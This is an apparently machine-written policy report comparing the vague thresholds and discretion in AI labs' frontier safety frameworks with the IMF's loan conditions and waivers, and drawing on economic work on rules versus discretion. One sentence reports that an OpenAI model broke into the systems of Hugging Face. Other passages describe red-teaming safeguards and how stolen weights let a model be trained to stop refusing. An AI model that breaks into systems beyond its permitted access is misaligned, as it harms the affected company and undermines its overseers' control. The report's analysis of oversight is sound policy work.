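# Vague Triggers in AI Safety Frameworks and the Record of Discretion in IMF and World Bank Lending

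## What is a conditional commitment, and where does discretion enter it?

A conditional commitment is a promise to do a stated thing if a stated condition is met. Lenders have long relied on such promises, and since 2023 so have the companies, or labs, that build the most capable AI models. Labs publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that state which model capabilities call for which safeguards, and who decides. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments struggling to meet their payments abroad, and the World Bank, which lends for development, attach policy conditions to their loans and have decades of experience with borrowers who miss them. A lab's promise about its product differs in many ways from a government's promise about its budget, but in both cases someone has to decide whether the condition has been met, and whoever decides may have reasons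 to prefer one answer.

### One promise from a safety framework

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical AI safety framework as a set of if-then commitments, under which the developer takes specified safety or security measures when a model reaches a threshold fixed in advance. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write such frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Most of these commitments remain voluntary, although California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

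A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. Some safeguards limit what users can get out of a model, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests or monitoring what people ask. Others protect the model's weights, the stored numbers that make up the trained system, because someone who steals them can train the model to stop refusing.

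Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the approach, works through one case in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The "if" is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them "a substantial chance" of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, such as a biological one. The "then" is that the developer may deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it, which probably means pausing development once the warning signs appear.

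To settle whether the "if" condition is met, developers would have to give novices some money, basic equipment and the model, ask them to build and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use substitutes. They can set volunteers laboratory tasks with a harmless organism, which is slow and expensive, or have a human expert play the part of the model over chat to learn where novices get stuck. Most often they just ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. A low score is reassuring, since a model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to be able to stand in for an expert. A high score is much weaker evidence that it can, because the model may have memorised similar questions, and answering them is easier than coaching a beginner through real laboratory work. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, with safeguards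 required when tests suggest that the model is close to having the ability, before it clearly has it.

A determination is a lab's formal judgment that a model has or has not reached a threshold. In a precautionary activation, the lab applies the stronger safeguards because it cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold, without determining that it has.

The "then" also needs testing. A red team tries to break the safeguards by extracting the dangerous advice, and the safeguards pass only if the team fails. Someone still has to choose how skilled the team should be and how long it should try.

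### One deficit target in an IMF loan

Conditionality is the practice of paying out a loan in parts as the borrower carries out agreed policies. The government sets out its plans in a letter of intent, often with a technical memorandum that defines how to measure each target. The IMF's Executive Board, whose directors represent the member countries, approves the arrangement. Under the IMF's *Guidelines on Conditionality* (2002), which still apply, an arrangement is a decision of the Board and not an international agreement, and staff avoid contractual language in the documents. A government that misses a target has therefore not broken a contract, but it loses its assurance of the next payment.

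IMF loan conditions carry different weights. A prior action is a measure the borrower must take before the IMF approves a loan or completes a review. A performance criterion is a target, such as a limit on the deficit, that staff can monitor objectively and that is important enough that missing it should interrupt payments. A structural benchmark is a reform, such as a plan to restructure a bank, that staff cannot monitor objectively or that is not important enough for missing it to justify stopping payments by itself. An indicative target is a number that often stands in for a performance criterion while the economic outlook is too uncertain for a binding one. If the borrower misses a structural benchmark or an indicative target, it needs no waiver, and the Board weighs the miss in the overall review.

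Togo's current loan shows how these parts fit together. In March 2024 the Board approved a 42-month arrangement, worth about US$403 million, under the Extended Credit Facility, which serves low-income countries. One performance criterion for the end of 2024 effectively capped the government's deficit, excluding interest payments. Tax revenue that year was 14.9 percent of GDP, as planned. But the authorities had recorded some operations "below the line", as financing for the deficit rather than as part of it. In the IMF's *Togo Second Review Under the Arrangement Under the Extended Credit Facility* (2025), staff counted one of these operations above the line, which meant that Togo had missed its target.

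A missed performance criterion blocks the next payment unless the Board grants a waiver, a decision to let the agreed benefit go ahead despite the missed condition. Under the guidelines, the Board must be satisfied that the programme will still succeed, either because the miss was minor or temporary or because the authorities have taken corrective action. Togo asked for a waiver and committed to better fiscal reporting and to steps that would make further debt surprises less likely. Staff backed the request. On 30 June 2025 the Board completed the review and released about US$60.5 million (IMF 2025). It also gave Togo an extra year, until 2027, to bring the present value of its debt below 55 percent of GDP. Staff had argued that the old path would force an undesirably large contraction in a country facing armed attacks in its north.

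Other borrowers have faced greater consequences for missing a criterion. Sierra Leone overspent in 2024, partly with money from its central bank, and its first review was delayed. The IMF (2025) reported in December 2025 that its Board had completed the first and second reviews together and waived several missed criteria because of corrective actions.

### Five points of judgment

The two promises call for judgment at the same five points.

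| Point of judgment | Promise about weapons advice | Limit on the deficit |
|---|---|---|
| Wording the trigger | How good must the advice be, and what chance of success is "substantial"? | Which deficit does the limit cover, and how large may it be? |
| Measuring whether it is met | Do the test results show that the model has reached the threshold? | Does a given operation count as spending or as financing? |
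| Judging whether the response suffices | Would a determined user reliably fail to get the advice? | Will the corrective steps put the programme back on track? |
| Excusing a failure | May the lab release the model although a required safeguard is missing? | May the payment go ahead despite the miss? |
| Amending the condition | May the lab rewrite the threshold or the safeguards? | May the Board loosen the targets still to come? |

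A trigger is a condition that, when met, sets off an agreed consequence, and its wording can decide the outcome before anyone measures anything. Ghana's government ran up large unpaid bills before the December 2024 election. The IMF's *Ghana Fourth Review Under the Arrangement Under the Extended Credit Facility* (2025) puts that year's deficit before interest at 3.3 percent of GDP and says that programme performance had deteriorated significantly. Yet Ghana had met every performance criterion due at the end of the year. The unpaid bills fell under an indicative target, which Ghana missed by a large margin, but none of the conditions it missed required a waiver. A new government passed a stricter budget, and in July 2025 the IMF's Board released about US$367 million.

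A drafting error can also cause a government to miss a criterion. In 2018 Malawi missed its budget balance target by 0.9 percent of GDP because it overspent. It missed a second criterion, on foreign borrowing at market-like terms, because of what the IMF (2018) called a technical oversight in the memorandum that defined it. The government requested waivers for both. A count of waivers would treat the two alike, though forgiving a drafting error is hardly lenient in the way that forgiving overspending might be.

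Measurement depends heavily on who supplies the figures. Sri Lanka drew IMF money while failing to meet a criterion on unpaid obligations, because ministries reported late and officials misunderstood the definition of "arrears". The IMF described the errors as inadvertent in a statement quoted in Ada Derana's *IMF Grants Waivers to Sri Lanka Over Inaccurate Data*. Labs can make similar errors without any ill will. A model can look harmless because the testers prompted it badly or gave it too few tools, and the people best placed to notice these mistakes usually work for the lab.

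The last two rows of the table, waivers and amendments, are easy to confuse. A waiver excuses one miss and leaves the condition in place, while an amendment changes the condition itself, before or after the miss. The Board granted Togo both at one meeting, and its acting chair spoke of a "limited relaxation" of the deficit target for 2024, a year that had ended six months earlier. Labs have ample room to amend their policies, since all twelve frameworks that METR compared include provisions for updating them. This report uses "waiver" for labs only by analogy, to mean a decision to go ahead without a required safeguard, whatever the lab calls it.

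The table does not show who answers the questions. Togo's finance ministry could ask for a waiver, but the Board decided whether to grant it. Under most AI safety frameworks, the lab writes the threshold, runs the tests, rates its own safeguards and revises the framework, sometimes with outside advice.

### Vagueness, discretion and weak enforcement

Only some of this is vagueness. A condition is vague when a reader who has all the facts still can't tell from its wording whether it has been met. "A substantial chance" is vague. Suppose someone could run the impossible experiment, and 15 percent of the novices succeeded. Experts who accepted the result could still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold. They would need more precise wording or someone with the authority to decide, since better tests would not settle the question.

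That authority is discretion. It often accompanies vague wording, since somebody has to decide how the words apply, but it can also exist when the wording is precise. Togo's deficit limit was a number, and the Board could still excuse the miss. Vague wording can also leave the promising party with no discretion, if a court or regulator makes the final decision on what the promise means.

Enforcement is weak when a rule is clear but breaking it has no consequence. For example, a framework might require a particular test before every release, and a lab might skip the test without penalty or explanation. Enforcement slippage is the gap between the consequence a rule prescribes and the one that follows. The IMF's rules allow the Board to grant waivers under stated conditions, so a waiver counts as slippage only when the borrower has not met those conditions.

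In practice the line is hard to draw because the test for a waiver is itself vague. A precise target can therefore leave about as much discretion as a vague one. The guidelines give no numerical threshold for "minor". They also refer to corrective actions the authorities have taken, whereas staff supported Togo's request in view of its "commitment" to such actions. Staff may have been generous or may just have phrased this loosely, since by the time of the decision the government had already published a note on its budget execution and debt. According to an IMF paper of May 2002, written while the current guidelines were in preparation, readers had interpreted some of the older guidance, including that on waivers, "so loosely as to have lost much of its force".

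Sharper wording makes a framework less vague but doesn't change who can excuse noncompliance. Handing the decision to an outsider changes who holds the discretion, but the outsider must still work with whatever wording the lab has written. Neither change achieves much if nobody can impose a consequence.

### Prudent flexibility or self-excuse?

The discretion that labs keep for themselves could let them respond sensibly to dangers nobody could specify in advance, or let them excuse themselves when a promise becomes burdensome. Because the same clause can serve both purposes, the evidence has to come from how people use their discretion rather than from a framework's wording.

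If discretion works as flexibility, labs should sometimes use it against their own commercial interest, by applying costly safeguards when the evidence is unclear or by holding back a release. Their reasons should match the tests they published beforehand, and outsiders who see the same results should mostly reach the same conclusion. In IMF and World Bank lending, waivers should mainly cover small misses, accidents and shocks from abroad, and the governments that receive them should tend to recover.

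If decision-makers were using discretion to excuse themselves, the record would look different. They would repeatedly read mixed evidence in the way that suited them. Labs would rewrite thresholds just as a model approached them, or cite rivals' conduct as a reason to do less themselves. Lenders would base leniency more on political friendships, or on their own wish to keep lending, than on how far a borrower had missed its targets, and the same governments would return having missed the same targets.

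Frequent waivers fit either account, since an institution that grants them may be sensibly forgiving missed targets that were unrealistic, or may be unable to refuse. Togo is again an example. The IMF's *Togo* (2026) records further requests for waivers at the next reviews, and Channel Africa reports that the IMF granted them for "minor and temporary" breaches, citing delayed outside funding and administrative constraints among the causes. Either a lax lender or a patient one dealing with a poor country in difficulty could have made those decisions. Similarly, the absence of a disaster does not show that a lab's judgment was good, because a lab can decide badly and be lucky.

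Loans are only indirect evidence about labs. Governments have borrowed on these terms for decades, while labs have made few determinations, largely on evidence they hold themselves, and a budget deficit is far easier to measure than a model's ability to coach a novice. The comparison is still useful because a government has to ask a separate body for a waiver, and that body can refuse, whereas a lab judges itself. If decisions have been lenient even with a separate body making them, a lab has less to prevent leniency in its own.

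## How precise are the thresholds and safeguard requirements that labs publish?

Precise wording could partly make up for the lack of an outside judge. If a lab published exact enough thresholds, anyone who saw the test results could check the lab's decision about whether a model had crossed them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have both published long frameworks with a fair number of figures in them. But neither lab gives a figure for how much risk may remain when it releases a dangerous model, and a figure there would probably constrain it most.

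### The texts in force

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and OpenAI plans to replace at least part of it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was under way in August 2026, after an OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described the change more mildly, writing that it would "evolve" the framework. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* (2026) still applied the April 2025 wording to a new model, Astra. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the highest threshold, but it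 judged that Astra had reached that threshold while the old text still applied.

Both labs keep these policies separate from the documents they write for regulators. In May 2026 OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European rules, and warned in it that the older framework may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI (2026) still calls the older framework "the foundation" of its approach. Anthropic also addresses California's definitions in separate compliance documents. A regulator would therefore not necessarily hold either lab to the thresholds in its better-known policy.

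### What sets off the stronger safeguards

Anthropic's first threshold covers AI that can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is its High threshold for biology and chemistry, which a model reaches if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. Both labs are fairly clear about who the user is. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic technical background, and OpenAI counts anyone with basic relevant training as a novice. But neither explains how much help counts as "significant" or "meaningful".

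Anthropic describes its next threshold, for novel weapons, in much more detail. The user is now a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model must be able to stand in for a specialist whose expertise only a few hundred people in the world have, and the weapon must be able to cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. This detail makes the threshold less vague, so two experts could argue productively about whether a model meets it. But they still couldn't run the experiment, so the threshold is about as hard to measure as the previous one.

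OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds are looser. A model is rated High if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". A model can reach Critical, the top level, by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. When a case comes up, OpenAI has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how much hardening is reasonable.

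The most exact threshold in either document shows that exactness can delay warning. OpenAI defines Critical self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI, in two ways. The first is a model that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI rightly labels this a lagging indicator, since the acceleration would have gone on for months before anyone could confirm it. The second definition, "a superhuman research-scientist agent", is vaguer but is meant to give earlier warning. Anthropic has struggled with its own threshold for automated AI research, which it reworded in April and again in July 2026.

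OpenAI also uses "indicative thresholds", which are scores on automated tests that it chooses in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. Like the IMF's indicative targets, they inform an overall review but do not determine its outcome on their own. The test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from different departments. The group uses "holistic judgment" of all the evidence to decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold, or it can ask for deeper research. The framework's main text does not give the indicative scores.

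In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, arguing that such tests may miss new risks or trigger a warning too early. It now builds a case from whatever evidence it has at the time.

### How good the safeguards have to be

OpenAI promises to deploy a High model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm unusually clearly, as death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it does not specify how unlikely such harm must become. OpenAI would comply with the text whether it accepted an annual risk of one in a thousand or one in a million.

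In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that announced the current text, OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for what those two words mean in practice. The framework mostly sets out a procedure. For each deployment, OpenAI lists how the model could cause severe harm, picks safeguards against each possibility, and chooses how to measure whether they work and what result counts as a pass. OpenAI might argue that malicious users can't get past the model's refusals, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people will have access. An appendix gives examples, but OpenAI warns readers not to treat them as "a definitive checklist".

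This approach is reasonable, and it requires staff to write down what success would look like before they claim it. But OpenAI sets the standard for success itself for each deployment, and its list of public disclosures does not include that standard. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify any level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

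OpenAI's firmest language concerns Critical models. The company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The requirement to halt is clear, but OpenAI writes the standard, so it has a large say in when the halt ends. It would still have to judge that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, which again depends on that vague phrase.

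Anthropic's test is whether a developer can make a "strong argument" for safety. At the first weapons threshold, the developer must argue that using the model or stealing its weights will not make individuals and small teams "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm." Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It thinks the best remedy would be for third parties with authority over all the leading developers to determine which arguments are adequate.

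The vagueness of "strong argument" may matter less than where Anthropic has put the phrase. The core of the policy is a table with one column for thresholds, one for Anthropic's own plans and one for its recommendations to the whole industry. The strong argument belongs to the recommendations, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. (The policy's first version went further, as GovAI, a research organisation, recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*: it committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time.)

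For the first weapons threshold, Anthropic itself plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, which it calls ASL-3. These include filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, models that screen conversations for dangerous content. Anthropic expects this to satisfy the industry recommendation but does not guarantee it. An outsider with access could check such a promise more easily than they could judge whether an argument is strong, because they could compare the new protections with an existing system.

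At the threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry defend against even well-resourced attackers, with security roughly at SL4, the fourth of five levels defined by the research institute RAND. For itself, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, extended to more kinds of use, along with some work for policymakers on detecting the threat. The minimum strength of its own protections is the same as in the previous row, even though the danger is greater.

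Anthropic can also drop a safeguard it has described and still comply with its policy if it meets two conditions. It publishes regular Risk Reports on its models, and promises either to keep its practices in line with them or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". It also says it should make "a strong attempt" to prevent lasting changes from significantly increasing risk.

### Who decides, and what the public learns

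At Anthropic, internal experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment may go ahead. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation". The Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards.

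At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group judges capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. A committee of the Board provides oversight. Under the framework, the group will also "strive" to recommend steps that are as targeted and "non-disruptive" as possible while still mitigating the risk. That is ordinary good management, but it means the people judging the danger have also been asked to consider disruption.

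| Point of judgment | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Wording the trigger | "Significantly help" people with basic technical training | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices |
| Measuring whether it is met | Internal experts weigh all the evidence, without tests named in advance | Automated tests with preset scores, then "holistic judgment" |
| Judging whether the response suffices | A "strong argument", as a recommendation to the industry; the chief executive and the scaling officer decide | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk; the advisory group recommends and leaders decide |
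| Excusing a failure | Anthropic may depart from safeguards it has described if it reports the change | Leaders may reject the group's advice; OpenAI may lower its requirements after a rival's release |
| Amending the condition | The chief executive and the scaling officer propose; the Board approves after consulting the Trust | The advisory group can recommend updates |

Anthropic's duties to publish are the most precise part of its policy. It must issue a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models as they stood no more than 30 days earlier. If it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. At least 200 employees must see the full report. In the public version, Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists, and explain whether it believes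 it has crossed a threshold and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anyone could spot a missed deadline, but an optimistic risk assessment would be much harder to detect.

OpenAI has no comparable timetable. For "major deployments" it promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each category, its reasons for deploying and, for models above a High threshold, information about safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this where necessary, for instance to protect intellectual property.

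Both labs provide for outside review, mostly at their own discretion. OpenAI will have third parties test a model if it deems that the deployment warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". Anthropic must commission a full external review if a report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public version is too heavily redacted for readers to meaningfully judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and its chief executive, scaling officer, Board or Trust can each decide that the redactions are that extensive.

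The Trust can also request a review, and it must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers can publish their disagreements, which could embarrass the company, but the policy does not let them stop a release. In a separate yearly review, a third party checks only whether Anthropic followed its main procedures.

### Risky compared with what?

Some thresholds count only the risk that a model adds to what is already available, so the choice of baseline matters. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI excludes what people could already do without frontier AI because it wants to track the harms that frontier AI newly makes possible. OpenAI drew its criteria for choosing which dangers to track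 partly from Meta's framework.

A fixed baseline year keeps the threshold from shifting as new models go on sale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice has a 1 percent chance of making a weapon with 2021 tools, 10 percent with a rival's model that is already on sale, and 11 percent with a lab's new model. The new model adds ten percentage points when measured from 2021 but only one when measured from the present. If every lab measured from the present, each could truthfully report a small addition while the novice's chance of success kept rising.

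OpenAI's framework contains a competitor clause, a provision that lets a lab relax its safeguards, or changes its duties, depending on what rival labs do. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and assess that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the risk everywhere and limit what its own safeguards could achieve.

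The public acknowledgement is useful because outsiders would know when OpenAI had used the clause. The promise to stay more protective than the rival is less useful, because that rival has by definition released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and if it loosened its safeguards further, OpenAI's minimum would fall too. The Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models above the threshold, whenever it judges whether safeguards suffice. OpenAI does not explain how much weight to give this risk, so a rival's release could arguably influence an ordinary decision without OpenAI having to invoke the clause or announce anything.

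Anthropic also gives a broader reason for considering competitors. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Its policy therefore commits it to delay in two cases, both limited to models that have crossed its threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it matches or exceeds them.

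Neither commitment covers the case that worries Anthropic most, in which a close rival has weak safeguards. The first does not apply because Anthropic is not far enough ahead, and the second applies only if every competitor is careful. Anthropic also commits to try to match a rival's better safeguard when it could do so at similar cost, but this commitment explicitly does not require delay. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing even where no commitment applies, which leaves the decision to its judgment.

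Uncertainty about rivals also has opposite effects in the two policies. OpenAI must confirm a rival's conduct before it may lower its safeguards, so its requirements stand if it can't find out. In Anthropic's policy, the same uncertainty means it has no duty to delay, because that duty requires clear or strong evidence about its rivals. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell. This may be the usual situation, since labs guard their unreleased models closely.

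Anthropic does make it harder to rely on comparisons with competitors. If it believes the industry is imposing a high level of risk, and justifies going ahead partly because its own share is small, it must publish how it compares with competitors, how that affected its assessment, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn about the risk and press for regulation. If the comparison plays "a major role" in the decision, the Board and the Trust must both approve the report. This is the only provision in either policy that takes the final decision away from the executives when they rely on a competitor's behaviour, although somebody at Anthropic still has to decide whether the role was major.

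### Scores for twelve frameworks

In work first published in December 2025, researchers scored twelve companies' frameworks and found similar looseness across the industry. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses and evaluates them, treats them, and governs the whole process. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. Commitments were often so vague that the researchers found it difficult to predict what a company would do, assess whether its planned response was adequate, or determine whether it had kept its word.

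The scores are based only on documents, so a careful lab with a thin framework would do badly, and different weights would change the scores. The researchers also acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But inexperience cannot explain the whole shortfall, because a company that adopted every leading practice already in use at its peers would score 54 percent, three times the median. The other 46 percent of the marks are for things that no framework provided.

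Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 in February 2026 and has amended it four times since, so the 34 percent figure for Anthropic may not apply to the current version. OpenAI was still using its April 2025 wording in September.

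## When is it better to leave a condition open to judgment?

A more exact framework isn't always a better one, so a low mark for vagueness doesn't always mean that a framework should be made more exact. Lawyers and economists were debating when to limit a decision-maker's discretion, mostly in the context of courts, central banks and trade treaties, long before AI labs wrote safety frameworks. There are good arguments both for and against discretion, and economists have also worked out roughly how much to allow when both apply.

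### Writing conditions in advance

A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing, since lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while courts decide what a standard requires afterwards. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards usually take more work to use, because drivers have to guess what speed a court would accept and the court then has to decide.

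An exact rule takes lawmakers more work to draft than a standard that leaves the condition open to judgment, but it leaves people less to interpret each time the question comes up. Rules therefore suit conduct that many people repeat in much the same form. A lab releases only a few major models a year, and each may have abilities that its predecessors lacked, so the lab could spend a lot of effort on an exact threshold that it applies once or never. Considering effort alone, a standard looks like the better choice for labs.

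Kaplow treats the level of detail as separate from whether a provision is a rule or a standard, since a standard can be long and specific. Anthropic's detailed threshold for novel weapons is still a standard, because experts have to decide how it applies once the model exists.

Rules do have one advantage that matters for safety, which is that people are more likely to comply with a law if they can easily find out what it requires before they act. An engineer planning next year's security work can prepare for a named security level more easily than for somebody's "holistic judgment".

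Exact conditions also become outdated. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, discusses thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model. Computing power is easy to measure, and more of it has generally meant more capable models. But developers have found ways to get the same capability from less computing power, so a fixed limit can miss a small dangerous model and flag a large harmless one. The brief recommends such limits only as a first filter.

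A direct limit on risk would not become outdated in this way, but nobody knows how to set one reliably. Aviation regulators can cap the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records of well-understood failures, and AI has no such records. This is the labs' best excuse for not publishing a figure for acceptable risk. Even so, the Frontier Model Forum warns that decisions may become "more ad hoc" without thresholds set in advance. The warning is somewhat credible because the Forum's members would benefit from looser rules.

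But a fixed baseline year could hold back a careful developer whose rivals are less strict, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025).

### Exceptions at a price

Trade negotiators can't foresee every crisis, so they usually write exceptions into the treaty. One such exception, the escape clause, lets a country temporarily suspend a concession without breaking the agreement. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models two governments that agree to keep trade barriers low but don't know how hard their own industries will press for protection. Without an escape clause, a government under extreme pressure has to cheat, and its partner may retaliate by ending the whole agreement. An escape clause lets the government raise its barriers, accept a penalty and then return to compliance.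 Its partner tolerates this because it may one day need the clause too.

How well an escape clause works depends on the size of the penalty for using it. A government in a crisis will abandon the agreement if the penalty is too high, but if it is too low, governments will use the clause constantly and the agreement will achieve little. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main post-war trade treaty, a country that used the escape clause had to compensate the affected exporters or accept equivalent retaliation. It could avoid compensating them by accusing them of "dumping", or selling at unfairly low prices, and some economists have called the dumping laws "a poor man's" escape clause.

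Rosendorff and Milner conclude that exceptions with a suitable penalty make agreements deeper and more durable, and that governments would never have signed some agreements without them. Labs could make the same argument, since a lab that had to keep every promise would probably promise less. But the argument only works if exceptions carry a penalty, and OpenAI and Anthropic face little penalty for theirs beyond having to disclose them.

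What a party must give up to use an exception matters more when outsiders can't check its reason for using it. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) studies governments that alone know how much political pressure they are under when the time comes to honour an agreement. A lab that cites unpublished test results to justify an exception is in a similar position.

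Lohmann explains in *Why Do Institutions Matter?* that a commitment can be both flexible and credible because of audience costs, the trust or support that decision-makers lose when others see them back out. Suppose a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, and would lose some political support by dismissing the banker. In ordinary years, the prospect of that loss protects the banker. In an extreme crisis, the government would accept the loss, and the banker, knowing this, gives in to the government before being dismissed.

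### Why a promise looks different later

The best-known argument against discretion applies even when nobody is selfish or short-sighted. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, describe a government that would prefer nobody to build houses on a flood plain. If people build there anyway, its best option is to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build, and the government ends up paying for flood defences it never wanted. Rational people would have stayed away if the government could have credibly promised to build no defences, or if it had outlawed building there.

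Economists call this time inconsistency. A plan that was best when someone made it is no longer best when it's time to carry it out, even though nobody's aims have changed. Patents raise the same problem, because once an invention exists, the public would gain if everyone could copy it freely, but a government that cancelled patents for that reason would discourage future inventors.

An honest lab could face the flood-plain problem too. Suppose it promises to have strong security in place before it finishes a dangerous model. If its managers expect it to make an exception rather than leave an expensive model idle, they will spend on training first and security later. The model will then be ready before the security is, and because delay is costly, an exception may be the most sensible choice left. If the managers had believed the lab would wait, they would have started on security earlier,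 and the lab might not have had to wait at all.

The same reasoning applies to loans. A government that expects a waiver has less reason to make unpopular cuts, and once it misses its target, stopping the loan may do more harm than good.

Kydland and Prescott allow for uncertainty, but only by letting a rule depend on things that everyone can observe. Their argument doesn't cover a decision-maker who has important private information, as labs usually say they do.

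### How much discretion to allow

Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2003), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, add that private knowledge. In their main example, workers set wages according to the inflation they expect, x. The central bank then sees a private signal, s, about how much inflation would suit the economy this year, and chooses actual inflation, m. The signal averages zero. Unemployment is U + x − m, where U is its natural rate, so surprise inflation puts people to work. The bank shares society's aims and wants to minimise

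½[(U + x − m)² + (m − s)²].

Once wages are set, the bank's best choice is m = (U + x + s)/2. Workers anticipate this and expect inflation of U, so actual inflation is U + s/2. If the bank had committed to the ideal plan beforehand, inflation would have been only s/2. Unemployment is U − s/2 either way, so the bank's discretion adds U to inflation in every state of the economy without reducing unemployment. But a rule fixing inflation at zero would also remove the s/2, which is the bank's useful response to what it knows.

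Asking the bank to report its signal honestly won't solve this, because it could claim every year that the economy needed a stimulus. The best solution is bounded discretion, in which the bank may do as it likes below a simple cap on inflation but may never exceed the cap, whatever it claims to know. Athey and colleagues prove that, under a standard condition on how the signals are distributed, no more elaborate scheme does better, including one that keeps track of the bank's past claims.

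The tightness of the cap should depend on the temptation, which U measures here. Suppose the signal ranges evenly from −2 to 2. If U is zero, the bank should have complete discretion. As U rises towards 2, the cap should tighten, and from 2 upwards the bank should have no discretion. In the published version, Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005) conclude that discretion should shrink as the temptation grows relative to the importance of the private information.

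Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, reach a similar answer for people who want to save but know they will be tempted to spend. They don't yet know what they will need, so locking away a fixed sum would be too rigid. The best arrangement always includes a minimum level of savings, and under certain conditions it needs nothing else. People with the most urgent needs all save only the minimum. Giving them more flexibility would have no value, because with a free choice they would spend more than their earlier selves would have wanted in any circumstances.

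Amador and colleagues apply the same mathematics to governments that favor more spending than their citizens do, and to people who ignore the costs they impose on others. A lab that profits from a release while the public bears most of the danger resembles the second group. Halac and Yared extend the approach to budget rules for governments that are biased towards spending and face shocks that last for years.

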